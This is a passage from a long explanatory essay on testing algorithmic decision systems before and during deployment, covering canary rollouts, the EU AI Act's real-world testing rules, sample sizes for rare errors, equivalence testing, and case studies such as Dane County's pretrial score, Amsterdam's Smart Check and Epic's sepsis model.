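| 2 | 96 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 144 | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 192 | 8 | 15 | 16 |

The rule works quickly when version 4 is much worse than version 3. At a wrongful-flag rate of 16%, it would stop the canary after about 45 applications on average, within the first week. At 8%, it has only about a 60% chance of stopping the canary within four weeks, because it gives up some power to detect problems in exchange for letting the office check the results at any time. The rule also assumes that version 3's wrongful-flag rate is 4%. If the true rate has risen to 5%, false alarms will be more common, so the office should check the assumed rate against the control group.

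A canary deployment that sets off no alarm doesn't show that version 4 is safe. Eight wrongful flags among 192 applications would be what the office hoped for, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Lonkar therefore distinguishes three results: accept, reject and inconclusive. The old version stays in place after a reject or an inconclusive result. After an inconclusive result, the team can test further if it planned for this or uses a sequential method.

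### A canary that nobody visits

*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for robots controlled by language models. A new version of a skill, such as grasping, goes through a validator, a shadow replay and then a canary, which lasted 30 seconds in the paper's experiments on a simulated robot arm. The software promotes the new version if the measurements are good enough and otherwise rolls back. Missing evidence doesn't prevent promotion. One of the checks that the software has to pass, listed in an appendix, confirms that a canary with no traffic during the window ends in promotion.

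This has some merit in its original setting, because a robot may go for days without using a particular skill, and withdrawing every unused version would block most updates, including safety fixes. But a window with no requests provides no live evidence about the new version, and a fault in that version may be what stops requests from reaching it. Qin and colleagues also designed the system so that a robot keeps its existing certificate through such upgrades, while acknowledging that the new version may behave quite differently. A version could therefore inherit the certificate without ever having handled a live request.

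The rule would be dangerous in a benefits office. The robot software also leaves out events still waiting for human review, to prevent false alarms while an operator is on a break. If the office copied both rules and its investigations took six months, a four-week canary would end with every investigation pending and no recorded harm, and the software would promote version 4 automatically. An empty or unfinished canary should leave the old version in place until a person decides otherwise. The open-source tool described in Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* can already send a canary to a human for approval instead of promoting or failing it.

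### When the canary is a person

The most practical difficulty is that outcomes arrive late. The calculation of 250 applications assumed that the office learns at once whether a flag was wrongful. If the canary takes five weeks to collect those applications and each investigation takes six months, the full results arrive more than seven months after the start. The office could give priority to investigations from the canary and from a random part of the control group, treating both alike. It could also watch early signs such as complaints and the number of payments withheld, although these don't show which flags were wrong. While it waits, it should send new applications back to version 3, because leaving the 5% share running for six months would put another 1,250 people through a version that nobody had yet evaluated.

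Some harm also remains after a rollback. The office can pay arrears, but it can't give a family back the flat they lost because the rent was late. Lonkar makes the same point about agents that act on outside systems, and suggests a shadow run or human approval of each action where the consequences are serious. The office could require a second person to check version 4's flags before staff withhold payment. That would make the canary safer but less informative, because staff won't have the second check once version 4 is in full use.

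The third difficulty is fairness. Two people with identical applications may get different decisions because one was randomly assigned to version 4. A defender can reply that nobody yet knows which version is better, that everyone has the same chance of getting either, and that decisions already depend on which investigator an applicant gets. This reply is weaker for benefits than for an app, which users can delete if they dislike being test subjects. It also depends on the assignment being random. If managers picked one poor district because its branch was convenient, that district would bear all the risk. The office would learn little about its applicants by starting with employees, as some software companies do.

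### What the law requires

Article 60 of the EU AI Act regulates tests of high-risk systems on real people before the systems go on the market or into service. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The article would apply more clearly to an office's first model than to an update of one already in use.

The provider, meaning the body that develops the system, submits a test plan to a national supervisory authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's outputs. The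 provider must report serious incidents and either fix the cause or suspend or end the test. It is also liable for any damage.

Subjects must normally give informed consent. *Article 61*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to first explain the nature and aims of the test and any possible inconvenience. Subjects can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can have their data deleted.

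These are strong protections, but they work badly for fraud detection. People who have lied on their forms are unlikely to volunteer, and anyone who does volunteer can withdraw when an investigator calls. The results would then come from an unusually honest group. Consent may also not be free if applicants fear that refusing will look suspicious.

The exception for law enforcement applies where asking for consent would prevent the test. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects, and the provider must delete their personal data afterwards. Police could therefore run a new system in shadow mode without asking for consent, but a canary in which its alerts led officers to stop people would be hard to reconcile with the ban on negative effects. A benefits office that isn't acting for a law enforcement authority can't use the exception.

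In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35* requires agencies to phase in AI systems, for example by splitting cases between the old and new versions or by starting with a subset of users. But *Statement 36* says only that they "should" have a strategy and a mechanism for rolling back, so an agency could meet every requirement by expanding a system in stages without a plan for reversing the release. For pilots, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI technical standard* is only guidance. The standard covers AI for administrative decisions but excludes "automated decision-making", so the phasing requirement might not apply to a system that withheld payments without any staff involvement.

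### A randomised trial in Dane County

A canary of a few hundred cases can show that a new version is doing serious harm, but not that it does any good. An office that wants to show a benefit needs a larger trial that follows people for longer and measures the outcomes the office hopes to improve. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that many US courts use when deciding whether to release people awaiting trial.

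The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk of failing to appear in court and the risk of new criminal activity, each from one to six. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation to release the person on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or to demand cash bail. The commissioner, the judicial officer at the hearing, can ignore the recommendation.

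Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the allocation. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated the score for all of them. If the number ended in an even digit, the commissioner received a printout of the score and recommendation. Prosecutors couldn't see or influence the numbers, so this was close to a lottery. Randomisation ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first year produced these results:

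| | Score shown | Score not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 948 | 943 |
| Signature bond | 705 (74%) | 705 (75%) |
| New criminal activity | 259 (27%) | 264 (28%) |
| Failure to appear | 282 (30%) | 276 (29%) |
| New violent criminal activity | 60 (6%) | 49 (5%) |

A year's data could easily have missed a real change of three percentage points in new criminal activity, but the final results were similar. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that showing commissioners the score moved their decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people rated five for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But new criminal activity followed in 28% of all cases with the score and 27% without it. The researchers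 found no significant effect on missed court dates, violence, days in jail or racial fairness either.

The researchers' two best guesses at the reason are that the score did a poor job of separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, and that bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even a perfect score could have achieved little. A test of the score's accuracy would have missed the second problem, because it lies in the bail decision the score was meant to improve.

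It is harder to tell whether the commissioner's decisions became more accurate, because nobody knows whether a person given cash bail would have committed a crime if released on a signature bond. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show that randomisation lets researchers compare the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate. Because the groups are alike, about the same share of each would have committed no crime on a signature bond. If the commissioner gave signature bonds to more of those people in one group, he or she must have needlessly demanded bail from fewer of them.

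The first-year data showed no improvement in accuracy. The commissioner's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the score and 25% with it. Following the recommendation every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to the commissioner, largely because it would have demanded bail from more people who didn't need it.

This design, like a canary, can give a wrong estimate of a score's effect when the same person decides cases with and without it, as one commissioner did in the first-year data. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that someone who sees a score in only half of cases may give it less weight, to treat everyone consistently. Suppose a commissioner who disagrees with the score follows it 40% of the time when half of cases have scores, but 60% of the time when all do. The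 trial would then detect only two-thirds of the effect. It could instead overstate the effect if people tire of warnings as they see more of them.

Imai and colleagues tested whether one case influenced the next and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test looked at the order of cases and couldn't detect a habit judges form by seeing scores half the time. When they simulated giving one judge every score and another none, the measured effect on decisions changed as much as tenfold for non-white women. The simulation assumes that judges behave this way, so it shows only that the problem could be large. Randomising by judge or investigator would avoid the problem, but an office would need many of them. With only a few, a difference between two investigators could be mistaken for a difference between two versions of the system.

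The Dane County trial was one of a series. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from files alone, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the same files, which should make it easier to work out what the score added.

When randomisation ended in December 2019, Dane County officials began to receive the score for every assessed case, according to MDRC (2023), a research organisation that has studied the county's pretrial services. Griffin and colleagues reported their final results four years later. The county had planned how to start the trial and measure its effects, but it moved to full use before it knew whether the score had helped.

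## How large must a test be?

Whether officials can afford a test large enough to show that a serious error is very rare depends mainly on how rare they say it is. For the language model that reads applicants' letters for the benefits office, the worst mistake is to record a confirmed income as unconfirmed, because the applicant may then face an investigation. The office wants to claim that the model makes this mistake in fewer than one application in 1,000, so staff check a random sample by hand.

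### A test with no errors

Suppose the true error rate is p. The chance that one application is free of the error is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent applications all are is (1 − p)ⁿ. The office wants a model that is no better than the limit to have only a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. So after n error-free cases, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n.

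To support a claim that the system misreads at most one in 1,000 applications, the office needs to check about 3,000 and find no errors. If each takes ten minutes to check, that is 500 hours of work. A limit of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 applications, which is as many as the office receives in six years. Checking them would take one person roughly 30 years. The smaller test is feasible, but its limit still allows up to 50 misread applications a year.

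The 95% means that software worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It doesn't mean that software that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

### Separate answers for each group

The average error rate can be low even when the rate for one group is high. If the office wants the same assurance for each of ten groups of applicants, it needs 3,000 error-free cases from each, or 30,000 in all. It also has to sample each group separately, because a random sample of all applications would have to include about 150,000 to contain 3,000 from a group that makes up 2% of applicants. That group submits only 1,000 applications a year.

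If the model passes only when every group passes, the office doesn't have to make each group's test stricter to account for running ten tests. A group with too high an error rate still has at most a 5% chance of passing. But good models will often fail. A model with a true error rate of one in 10,000 in every group, a tenth of the allowed rate, would make three errors on average across 30,000 applications and have only a 5% chance of making none. The office can allow a few errors in each group, but it then needs more cases to keep the same protection against bad models.

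| Errors allowed per group | Cases needed per group | Chance that the good model passes in one group | Chance that it passes in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% | 42% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% | 77% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 99% | 92% |

A test that protects ten groups and usually passes a good model therefore takes about 77,500 applications, more than the office receives in a year and a half. Most offices would have to accept a looser limit for small groups or test fewer of them.

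### Repeated cases from the same people

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. At a threshold of 0.90, the Cognitec face-matching software returned no false positives in 3,914 searches. If the searches were independent, the upper limit on the false positive rate would be about 0.08%. But they came from only 401 people, and repeated searches for one person tend to give similar results. If each person counts once, the upper limit is about 0.75%, nearly ten times as high.

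The answer lies somewhere in between, and the published results allow a rough estimate. At a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) found a false positive rate of 2.7%, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have shifted the result) of 0.5 percentage points. If its 3,914 searches had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.26 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases, so the searches gave only as much information as about 1,050 independent ones. If the same was true at a threshold of 0.90, the limit is about 0.3%, and it would be far higher for the much larger national database.

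Clustering can also make a test unreliable if it uses cases in the order they arrive. Salako and Zhao use a simple model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous case failed. Suppose the language model misreads one application in 1,000 overall, but 90% of its errors are followed by another, perhaps because a scanner was dirty all morning. By their formula, it would have a 74% chance of reading 3,000 consecutive applications without an error, compared with 5% if errors were independent. The office can break up runs of errors by drawing its sample at random from the whole year.

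### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Testers often compare groups with a significance test. They assume that the groups have the same error rate, and reject that assumption only if the observed gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. They can rarely reject it with a small sample, because chance alone can then produce large gaps.

In its Cognitec and Corsight tests, NPL treated a difference that was not statistically significant as compatible with equitable performance. This makes a smaller test easier to pass. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec software returned false positives in 3.8% of searches for women and 1.5% for men. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, was 0.025, so NPL called the difference significant. With half as many people and the same rates, the p-value would have been about 0.11, and the same gap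 would have counted as compatible with equitable performance.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats this as a choice about the burden of proof. Its "optimist" presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and its "pessimist" presumes the reverse. Suppose a model should be at least 70% accurate for every group. With 1,000 people in a group, the optimist rejects the model if its measured accuracy is below about 67%. With 50 people, the same formula gives a threshold of about 58%. The optimist's rule therefore gives the least protection to the smallest groups.

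In equivalence testing, the office first decides how large a gap it can tolerate, then presumes that the real gap is at least that large. The system passes only if the data contradict this presumption. A convenient way to apply the test at the 5% level, given in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and check that all of it lies within the tolerance.

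Suppose the office will tolerate a gap of up to two percentage points between the share of women and the share of men it investigates needlessly. The table shows three possible results.

| Women and men in the test | Needlessly investigated (women, men) | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significant difference? | Shown to be within two points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of each | 10%, 6% | −0.5 to 8.5 | No | No |
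| 2,000 of each | 7.5%, 7% | −0.8 to 1.8 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 of each | 7.6%, 7% | 0.2 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |

An office that relied on statistical significance would accept the result of the smallest test, which has the largest gap, and object to the result of the largest test, where the gap is real but small. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence testing for compliance audits for both reasons. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes how a company took a similar approach to checking software that helps decide whether to approve medical treatment in advance. The company used significance tests only for initial screening, and based its main assessment on whether confidence intervals fell within a tolerance band set beforehand.

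This requires a larger sample. If the true rates are both 7%, the office needs about 2,800 women and 2,800 men for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within two percentage points. For a tolerance of one point, it needs four times as many.

The stricter standard would have changed the National Physical Laboratory's (NPL's) verdicts on facial recognition. NPL judged the Corsight software equitable at a threshold of 55, where it recorded false alerts on 0.83% of passes by Black women and none by White subjects (p = 0.47). The limit in use was one false alert per 1,000 people with a watchlist of 18,000, which corresponds to one per 100 with the test watchlist of 180,000. To show that the false-alert rate for Black women was below that limit, NPL would have needed about 300 of them without a single false alert, if each woman counts once, but it had 60. On that basis, the software would have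 failed even at a threshold of 63, where nobody triggered a false alert.

Software need not be banned because testers recruited too few people to show that it is equitable. A defender of NPL's approach could otherwise object that this standard would keep useful software out of service merely because the test was too small. A police force could publish the result as inconclusive, use a shorter watchlist and pay for more subjects, but it has no reason to do any of this if the verdict is "equitable".

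### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

The best-known argument against relying on tests comes from aviation. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit fails on average once in about ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure on a single computer, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

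Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also rejected two ways of avoiding the wait. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the rate of improvement. For one program, this method implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Two versions would almost never fail together if their failures were independent, but when researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than that.

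Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They showed that if an assessor starts with no view about a program and sees it run for some period without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, after 3,000 error-free applications at the benefits office, there is about an even chance of at least one error in the next 3,000.

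Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. A developer's record provides only limited evidence. If a method has succeeded on all ten previous projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds on the next is 11/12, or 92%. Proofs can contain mistakes, and they concern a formal description of the software rather than its behaviour in the world. Combining all this evidence helps only slightly. They attribute the problem to a shortage of evidence, which better statistical methods cannot fix.

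These arguments are sound, but they concern reliability far beyond what a benefits office needs to claim. A test can establish a limit of one error in 1,000 decisions. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could show even extreme reliability in about 16 months. The office's model is similar, since a computer can process years of applications quickly. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. For the office, checking takes ten minutes per letter, or months for a full investigation.

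Ashmore, who worked at Dstl, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. An official can apply this by working out 3/p, the number of cases the test needs, before writing the claim. If the answer is 300,000 hand-checked cases, the office should make a different claim.

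### Starting with evidence from before the test

Statisticians have looked for ways to test with fewer cases. One is Bayesian inference, which combines test results with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible error rate seemed before the test. But a convenient prior can contain unjustified assumptions. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then completes the prior in the way least favourable to the system.

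*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how an assessor's prior confidence in self-driving cars affects the amount of testing they need. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers. If the assessor already had 90% confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles would be enough. With 10% prior confidence, the cars would need 476 million.

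For the benefits office, suppose the developers aimed for an error rate of one in 10,000 (ε), and the office has prior confidence θ that they achieved it. The least favourable case is that a good model only just meets this target and a bad one is only just over the limit of one in 1,000 (p), where a test is least likely to expose it. The number of error-free applications the office needs is then about

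n = ln[19 × (1 − θ) / θ] / (p − ε)

The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%.

| Prior confidence that the model meets the target | Error-free applications needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| No prior used (classical test) | 3,000 |

An office that starts out 90% confident that a model meets the developers' target can test far fewer cases, but it needs evidence for that confidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, it would need a record of eight similar models that all met the target. Showing that one model makes fewer than one error in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free cases, so a record of eight would take about 240,000. A supplier with many customers might have such a record, but a single office with a new model would not, and a supplier's sales claims are no substitute. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the developers' target, however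 many cases the office tests, unless the office has further evidence.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to derive the worst-case chance that software will handle a given number of future cases without failing. If the office has 90% prior confidence and has seen 830 error-free applications, their formula gives at least an 88% chance that the next 1,000 will be error-free. They warn that the least favourable prior for one claim may be too generous for another, so an assessor has to redo the calculation for each claim.

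How much testing is enough also depends on how errors are recorded. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares an assessor who knows only that a system made an error with one who knows whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. After one error, the first assessor could regain confidence by watching enough further cases, but the second might never do so. If she thought it possible that good systems almost never miss a danger, one missed danger might show that this system was not good. The first assessor would regain confidence because she didn't know which kind of error had occurred. The benefits office should therefore record whether each misreading hurt or helped the applicant, as well as counting the misreadings.

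### Testing the hardest cases

An office can also concentrate its checks on the cases most likely to go wrong. Suppose 5% of applications include handwritten letters, which the model misreads most often. If the office already knows that the model misreads at most one typed application in 5,000, the overall error rate stays within one in 1,000 as long as the model misreads no more than 1.6% of the handwritten ones. The office can show this by testing about 190 handwritten applications and finding no errors, instead of testing 3,000 mixed ones.

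Nearly all of the saving comes from what the office already knew about typed letters, which would take 15,000 error-free applications to learn from scratch. Without that knowledge, extra handwritten letters would help the office find faults but would not reduce the total number of cases it needs. Littlewood and Strigini similarly regard software stress tests as a way to find faults rather than measure reliability, because engineers seldom know how much harder a stressful input is than a normal one. NPL's long watchlist is an exception because NPL had a rule for converting the results to shorter lists.

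A test does not need to cover any part of the claim that has been formally proved. Once a verifier has proved that the scoring model never counts a confirmed income against anyone, the office can devote all its testing to how well the language model reads letters.

### Asking less of the software

The remaining option is to avoid depending on extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the UK nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed to be safer than that, it needed a separate safety mechanism.

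The benefits office could have staff read the original letter whenever the model records an income as unconfirmed, before opening an investigation. If staff catch 90% of misreadings, a model that makes one error in 1,000 applications harms only about one applicant in 10,000. Showing that the model alone achieves that rate would take 30,000 error-free applications, whereas showing that staff catch at least 90% of misreadings takes only about 30 misreadings, if they catch every one.

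The office would have to plant those 30 misreadings among ordinary work, spread them across different staff and choose letters that the model really does misread. Easy examples would overstate how well staff catch the model's errors. A faint, crumpled letter that the model misreads may well be hard for the person checking it too, just as the three versions of a flight program fail together.

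## Do test results hold in live use?

Even a very large test may not predict how a system will perform in live use. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, is an unusually well-documented example of a system that did well in its last tests but badly in use. The city gave its code to Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law stopped it from sharing. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project's history.

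### How the city built Smart Check

An Amsterdam caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases, without bias against vulnerable groups.

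Smart Check is an additive model that uses 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model recommends an investigation if the score is above 0.56.

The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Over half of these cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. This difference affects what a score means. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of live applications deserve investigation, and that the scores are well calibrated on the training data. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. In live use, the odds have to be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, because deserving cases are so much scarcer:

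live odds = 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096

An applicant who only just crosses the threshold would therefore have about a 9% chance of deserving an investigation. The city would have to raise the threshold to about 0.94 to make that chance 56%. The calculation is only a guide because it assumes that innocent applicants look the same in both sets of data, but those in the training data had already made somebody suspicious.

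### Four measures of unfairness

The city tested the model on some past investigations that it had kept out of training. Held-out cases have the same mix as the training data and are labelled the same way, so testing on them can't reveal faults in the mix or the labels. The labels were a particular worry because, as the city admitted, they depended on staff's subjective judgement.

Lighthouse Reports gives four measures of how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

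| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongful flags, as a share of all flags in the group | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongful flags, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongful flags, as a share of those in the group who deserved no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

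The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants when measured by the false discovery rate, and harsher on everyone else when measured by the other three metrics. The city made a value judgement as much as a technical one when it chose to equalise the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Equalising the share of each group that a model wrongly flags can widen the gap in the false discovery rate, which is that share divided by the total share flagged. Suppose a model wrongly flags 15% of each group, but flags 35% of Dutch applicants and 50% of other applicants in total. Then 43% of its flags are wrong for Dutch applicants and 30% for the others.

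The percentages in the table also imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others deserved an investigation. These shares are close to the mix in the training data, so the table doesn't reliably show how many people the model would flag in practice.

### Re-investigating old applications

Next, the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This let the city measure the false positive share, which depends only on the flagged applications. For the applications the model didn't flag, the city had only the caseworkers' judgement.

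The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which public bodies rarely do before introducing a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

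The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality. Suppose the data contain 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and investigators labelled 400 of the Western applicants and 600 of the non-Western ones as worth investigating. If each of those 400 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 600 as 0.83, both groups contribute about 500. The developers apply the opposite weights to the applicants whom investigators cleared. This weakens the association the model can learn between features common among non-Western applicants and being worth investigating.

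After reweighting, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did the gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and people without children. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) finds in simulations that reweighting may be unable to raise one group's selection rate without lowering another's. The harm is greatest for small groups in which the outcome is common, and it doesn't show up in overall accuracy or parity measures. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that the model could still discriminate against, for example, women with a migration background.

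The city was satisfied with its internal tests, which showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. It stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, chose applications better than staff did and led to fewer needless investigations.

### The pilot

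The register entry listed a pilot planned for April to July 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot ran from June to August and covered all incoming applications. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time its flags could lead to real investigations.

The pilot contradicted all three of the city's claims. The number of investigations mostly rose, and the applications the model flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those caseworkers had flagged. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 the city's head of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project.

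Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for the original bias, or the 2023 applicants may have differed from those of 2021.

Chance may also explain part of it. Lighthouse Reports' methodology gives percentages without case counts or margins of error, so the following calculation is rough. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women and 80 wrongly flagged men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time, and the data would be consistent with women being anywhere from 8% less likely to 61% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, however, the same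 ratio would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The bias by nationality also reversed, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern.

### The missing comparison group

Accounts differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. In Pulitzer Center's story, a human and the model reviewed each application at the same time. Lighthouse Reports' methodology states that the model fully replaced the old procedure, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register entry may reconcile these accounts. Under the city's plan, staff checked every flagged application before anyone opened a full investigation, and they could still refer an unflagged one. But decisions by staff who know the model's recommendation don't show what caseworkers would have decided without it.

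The city therefore had to compare its summer 2023 results with older ones. If more women than usual had applied that summer with odd but honest paperwork, caseworkers might have wrongly flagged more women too. This is a serious possibility because caseworkers had earlier shown bias against women and Dutch nationals, and the pilot found the same pattern.

A canary with random assignment would have sent some applications through the old procedure during the same weeks. If caseworkers flagged 7% of their share and the model flagged 14%, about 300 applications on each side would usually have been enough to detect the difference. The city could have raised the threshold or stopped using the model long before it had screened 1,600 people.

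A canary would have given the city a fair comparison, but establishing the gap between women and men would have taken much longer. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, the city would have needed about 3,200 women and 3,200 men for an 80% chance of detecting a rate 22% higher for women. That is about a year's applications at the pilot's pace. The city would have needed about four times as many applications to show that the model's gap was that much wider than the caseworkers'.

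### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

A better-known disappointment is Epic Systems' model for warning US hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018. It had built and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

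*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with an alarm involved sepsis.

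Much of the difference came from how sepsis was defined and dated. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore partly learning to predict what doctors already suspected. The researchers used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used an imprecise definition of sepsis. A larger test using Epic's definition would have produced the same inflated result.

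Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also make the model miss more patients and leave the AUC unchanged.

The model's accuracy varies from place to place, so the Michigan figure isn't its true accuracy either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside validations, which means the model did worse than guessing in one setting and matched Epic's best figure in another.

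Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 live encounters at four health systems. The new version raised the alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients, allowing the direct comparison that Amsterdam lacked. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's results carried over to live use fairly well.

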